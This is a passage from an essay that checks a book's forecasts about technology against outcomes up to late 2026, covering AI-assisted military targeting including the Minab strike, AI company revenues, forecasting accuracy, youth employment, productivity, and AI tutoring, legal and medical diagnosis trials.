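|---|---|---|
| Maven, American targeting software | Finds possible targets in images and other data, and suggests weapons | Approve each strike |
| Ukrainian drones with last-stage guidance | Follow a target to impact, even if the enemy jams the radio link | Choose the target |
| Phalanx, a gun on warships | Detects incoming missiles and fires at them | Switch on the automatic mode |
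| Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s | Searches an area for enemy radars and dives into them | Choose the area and launch it |

The last two select their own targets, and both are older than the book. Sutherland mentions ship defences of this kind as an exception to commanders' insistence that a human should give the order to fire. Sailors are too slow to react to a fast missile. Such weapons detect something easy to recognise, such as a radar signal. Finding a soldier or a lorry among civilians is much harder.

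Ukraine has gone furthest towards automating ordinary strikes. Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that automated guidance in the last stage of flight raised a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The pilot still chooses the target, but jamming gives both sides a strong reason to automate more of the task. Drones may already have attacked targets that no pilot chose. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that they could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that they had done so, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to select the target. Mabus's expectation has proved partly right, since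 unmanned weapons are widespread but fully autonomous ones are still uncommon or hard to confirm.

Software that proposes targets has spread faster. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage, and the company Palantir later built it into a system that combines many sources of information and helps officers plan strikes. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Probasco of Georgetown University, describes an army exercise in which about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. The software's main attraction is speed. It is not always better than people at recognising objects, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%.

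The United States used Maven on a large scale in the war on Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers work in parallel and can prepare targets in advance, so the rate alone does not show that they approved strikes without thinking. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to out-of-date intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

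AI's role in that strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If the cause was an old record that still marked the building as military, a person using the same record could have made the same mistake, though perhaps with more time to notice it.

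Sutherland had written about almost exactly this danger. The Pentagon was paying for software that would help people decide on strikes, not replace them. It would check a planned strike against the norms of war and warn, for instance, if missile fragments might reach a school playground, which it could do only if its data showed the school.

Sutherland also quotes Emmanuel Goffi, a specialist in robotic warfare with the French air force, who feared that responsibility for deaths would become extremely diluted once machines gave the order to fire, because nobody can charge a robot with a war crime. By all accounts, people gave the order at Minab, but nine months later the Pentagon had still not said publicly who was responsible.

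## AI companies, jobs, productivity and services

### Waves of investment

Ann Winblad, the venture capitalist who wrote the chapter on investors, divides the history of computing into seven waves, from the mainframes of the 1950s to AI. Many new companies start in each wave, but few succeed. Franklin told the Carnegie Council in April 2017 that each wave takes about ten years and that the AI wave was about four years old, so some very large companies might emerge in the mid-2020s. A ten-year wave that began in about 2013 would end in about 2023, slightly earlier than Franklin's date.

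Winblad's chapter gives a vaguer timescale. In the Persian edition (Franklin and Standage), she dates the start of AI investment to about 2010 and expects the winning companies to take several decades to mature. Her seven waves start about nine years apart on average, which may be the source of Franklin's figure. But a company can take longer to grow than the gap between waves. Microsoft, her main example, took 15 years to reach $1 billion in annual revenue.

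OpenAI started in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI reached $1 billion in annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) in 2023, and Anthropic did so at the beginning of 2025. By July 2026 the two companies together had reached $100 billion, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). By September Anthropic alone was at around $65 billion. Franklin's version of the forecast came true, and its timing was remarkably good.

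However, nobody investing in start-ups in April 2017 could have bought shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory that did not set up a company able to take investors' money until 2019, and Anthropic did not yet exist. Investors were excited about firms such as Element AI in Montreal, which raised $102 million in June 2017 and sold itself three years later for a reported $230 million. Some start-ups of the period did well, such as Databricks, a data-analysis company founded in 2013 that passed $4 billion in annualised revenue in 2025. Franklin recommends following the money to foresee technology's future. Doing so in 2017 would have led to the right industry but not to its two most successful new companies.

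Winblad also warned that newcomers would have to compete with the winners of earlier waves, including IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and that investors should lower their hopes of a newcomer overtaking them. This has proved partly right. Training large models takes so much computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic sought backing from the older companies. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Google's parent company had revenue of over $400 billion in 2025, still far more than OpenAI or Anthropic. But Anthropic's annualised revenue is already close to IBM's revenue for 2025.

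The chapter opens with a walk on a North Carolina beach in 1985, when Bill Gates told Winblad how Microsoft, whose annual revenue was then about $140 million, might reach $500 million. He found it hard to see how it could grow much beyond that. By 2015 its revenue was $93 billion.

Forecasters have recently made the same kind of mistake about AI. Todd compared 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

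| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress) | about $65 billion |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
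| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

These misses are related. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and Todd admits being unsure in early 2025 whether that would last. Anyone who wrongly expected it not to last would have forecast too low on nearly every measure. Todd may have forecast too high on one measure, predicting $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

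Winblad's chapter also discusses a 1993 prediction by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge that machines would overtake human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Winblad thinks that unlikely, and four years of that period remain.

### Jobs

Franklin told the Carnegie Council that the transition for workers was the biggest concern to come out of the book. He was fairly optimistic about the long term, because most people today do jobs that nobody imagined before the Industrial Revolution. But he wrote that November that "robots may well destroy jobs faster than new ones are created", at least for a while.

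If that had happened across the economy, total employment would have fallen. The number of people on American payrolls instead rose from about 146 million in early 2017 to about 158 million at the end of 2025. Unemployment was 4.7% in January 2017 and 4.4% in December 2025. Franklin's claim has not proved true so far.

Economists have found signs of job losses among young people, though, which national totals can hide. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University used monthly ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared age groups within the same firms so that company-wide job cuts would not distort the result. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had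 fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. There was no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations.

In August 2026, the same economists found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap also widens when employers hire more young people for other work, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of those jobs.

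France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen further since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. Total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff.

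Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs that AI barely affects, which suggests a more general cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and cautious employers often stop hiring beginners first. The American comparison within firms partly separates AI's effect from such causes, but a firm can also cut back on junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI.

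Studies of people who use AI have found even smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had made no measurable difference to either, and the estimates ruled out average effects of more than about 1%. However, the data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

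Lynda Gratton's chapter on work is harder to score. Its main conclusion, that successful organisations will be the adaptable ones, is too vague, since almost any company that survives can be called adaptable afterwards. Gratton is more specific about careers. She argues that automation has removed the middle rungs of the career ladder, leaving beginners with no obvious way up, and that this will probably continue. Evidence since 2022 suggests that the damage is at the bottom of the ladder instead, if AI is responsible for the decline in young people's hiring.

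She also expects the number of freelancers to grow, and cites 53 million in the United States in 2014. The freelance marketplace Upwork, which helped produce that estimate, counted 64 million in 2023. It counts anyone who did some freelance work during the year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only people whose main job is independent contracting, and their share of employment rose from 6.9% in 2017 to 7.4% in 2023. Gratton's forecast is partly right, because freelancing has grown but most workers still have an ordinary employer.

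### Productivity

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, largely determines how fast living standards can rise. In his chapter, Ryan Avent considers whether digital technology will speed up productivity growth. He presents both sides of the debate and agrees with the optimists.

The leading pessimist is the economist Robert Gordon, who argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that electricity, cars, indoor plumbing and modern medicines changed life far more than computers have. American output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970, but by only 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. Gordon expects ageing populations and growing inequality to slow growth further. He thinks even driverless cars will make little difference, because people do most of their productive work after they arrive.

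Avent thinks the benefits of free services such as Wikipedia and Google's search engine, which productivity statistics may miss, explain only a small part of the slowdown. Similar gaps in the data existed in the late 1990s, when measured productivity was growing quickly, and economists' estimates of the missing value are much too small to account for the slowdown.

He puts more weight on how fast computing improves. In an old story, the inventor of chess asks a king for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Each square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares combined, but the king barely notices how much rice he owes until the second half of the board. Each doubling of computing power likewise adds as much as all the previous doublings combined. But more computing power raises output only if someone finds profitable work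 for it.

Avent's best argument is about how long that takes. The economist Paul David described the process for electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved little, and the big gains came decades later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the flow of work. Avent reproduces a comparison by Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago, in which American productivity follows similar paths in the electric and computer ages, with long flat stretches before it rises sharply.

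He also suggests that cheap labour can delay automation. A shop has little reason to buy self-service tills while it can hire cashiers for low wages. Workers replaced by machines compete for the remaining jobs, which keeps wages low and makes further automation less attractive.

Gordon's book forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. By mid-2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put average growth since the end of 2019 at 1.8% a year. It reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of the range of year-on-year growth over the past two years. Growth has so far been faster than Gordon forecast, although it is still well below the 2.8% of the best period he identified.

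The difference should not be credited to AI. Productivity jumped in 2020, when the pandemic put many low-paid service workers out of work and so raised the average output of those who remained, and it fell in 2022. Swings of this size could easily hide any effect of AI. If AI helps with 5.7% of work, Todd's figure for the end of 2025, and cuts the time needed for that work by a quarter, total working time would fall by 1.4%. That is less than half a percentage point a year over the three years since ChatGPT's release.

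Data-centre construction also makes AI's effect on productivity harder to measure, because it adds to national output now, whether or not the centres' customers later become more productive. Companies also spend many hours learning to use AI and reorganising their work, and statisticians count the hours but not the knowledge gained. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises.

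Avent's forecast of faster growth can't be settled until 2050. His argument about delay could be used to excuse any disappointing figure, but he cites an estimate by economists Susanto Basu and John Fernald that the benefits of new technology take about five to 15 years to appear. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, AI's benefits should appear in the productivity figures between about 2027 and 2037. If they haven't appeared by 2037, Gordon's side of the argument will look much stronger.

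Avent also worried that most of the gains would go to company owners and a few specialists. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of America's gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 with a share below half. This fits his worry, although labour's share was declining long before chatbots.

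### Education, law and medicine

Franklin expects data to make education and law "cheaper, faster and more widely available". The idea comes from Kenneth Cukier's chapter, which describes mass schooling as a production line that teaches everyone the same thing at the same speed. Cukier predicts that by 2050 software will adapt to each pupil, as private tutors once did for the rich. A pupil who quickly answers three questions on trigonometry will move on to something harder, and one who struggles with circles will get more practice.

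AI tutors can already do this cheaply and at any hour, but three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results on whether pupils learn more.

The best result came from Sierra Leone. Google DeepMind, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (June 2026), reported that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons using its Gemini tutor raised pupils' mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a year of typical progress there, and would move an average pupil in a class of 100 from the middle to about 40th place. Google was testing its own product, but the size of the gain is plausible, because Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020), found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations across 96 trials of tutoring, nearly all by people. However, the strongest pupils in Sierra Leone gained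 the most, which counts against Franklin's hope that the technology might reduce inequality.

Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (August 2026) covers 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy, a website of free lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor built in. The main problem was that pupils rarely used the tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it.

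Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (October 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university. It found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 64th. This may be because students let the tutor do work they would otherwise have learned from.

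Franklin's claim about education has proved partly right. Tutoring has become cheaper and more widely available, but the trials suggest that learning depends heavily on how schools organise it. The pupils who gained most had a teacher leading the sessions, so schools may save less on teachers than the price of the software suggests.

Cukier expected algorithms to search legal documents, find precedents and write first drafts, with human lawyers checking the results. Language models now do all of this, over twenty years ahead of his date, and checking has proved essential. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Cukier left open whether clients would pay less. Large American law firms raised their rates by more than 6% in 2024, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute. People who cannot afford a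 lawyer can now get a free explanation of an eviction notice from a chatbot, but it cannot represent them in court. This claim too is partly borne out, since legal work has become faster and basic advice more available, but lawyers have not become cheaper.

Gianrico Farrugia's chapter on health care predicts that AI tools will outperform doctors at some diagnostic tasks. Microsoft tested something close to this in a study published in *Science* in October 2026 and summarised in the company's *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored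 80% and the physicians 47%.

The harder cases somewhat favour the AI, since a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the system was well ahead on those too. A simulation leaves out much of a doctor's job, such as examining a frightened patient or noticing that someone's account is inconsistent. But Farrugia claimed only that AI would be better at some tasks, and that has proved correct.

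In ordinary care, AI usually works alongside doctors. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with over 100,000 women, reported by Hernström and colleagues in 2025, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than those who did not, and had 44% fewer scans to read. In Franklin's summary of his chapter, Cukier predicts that technology will not replace doctors, teachers and lawyers and might even increase the need for them. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists.
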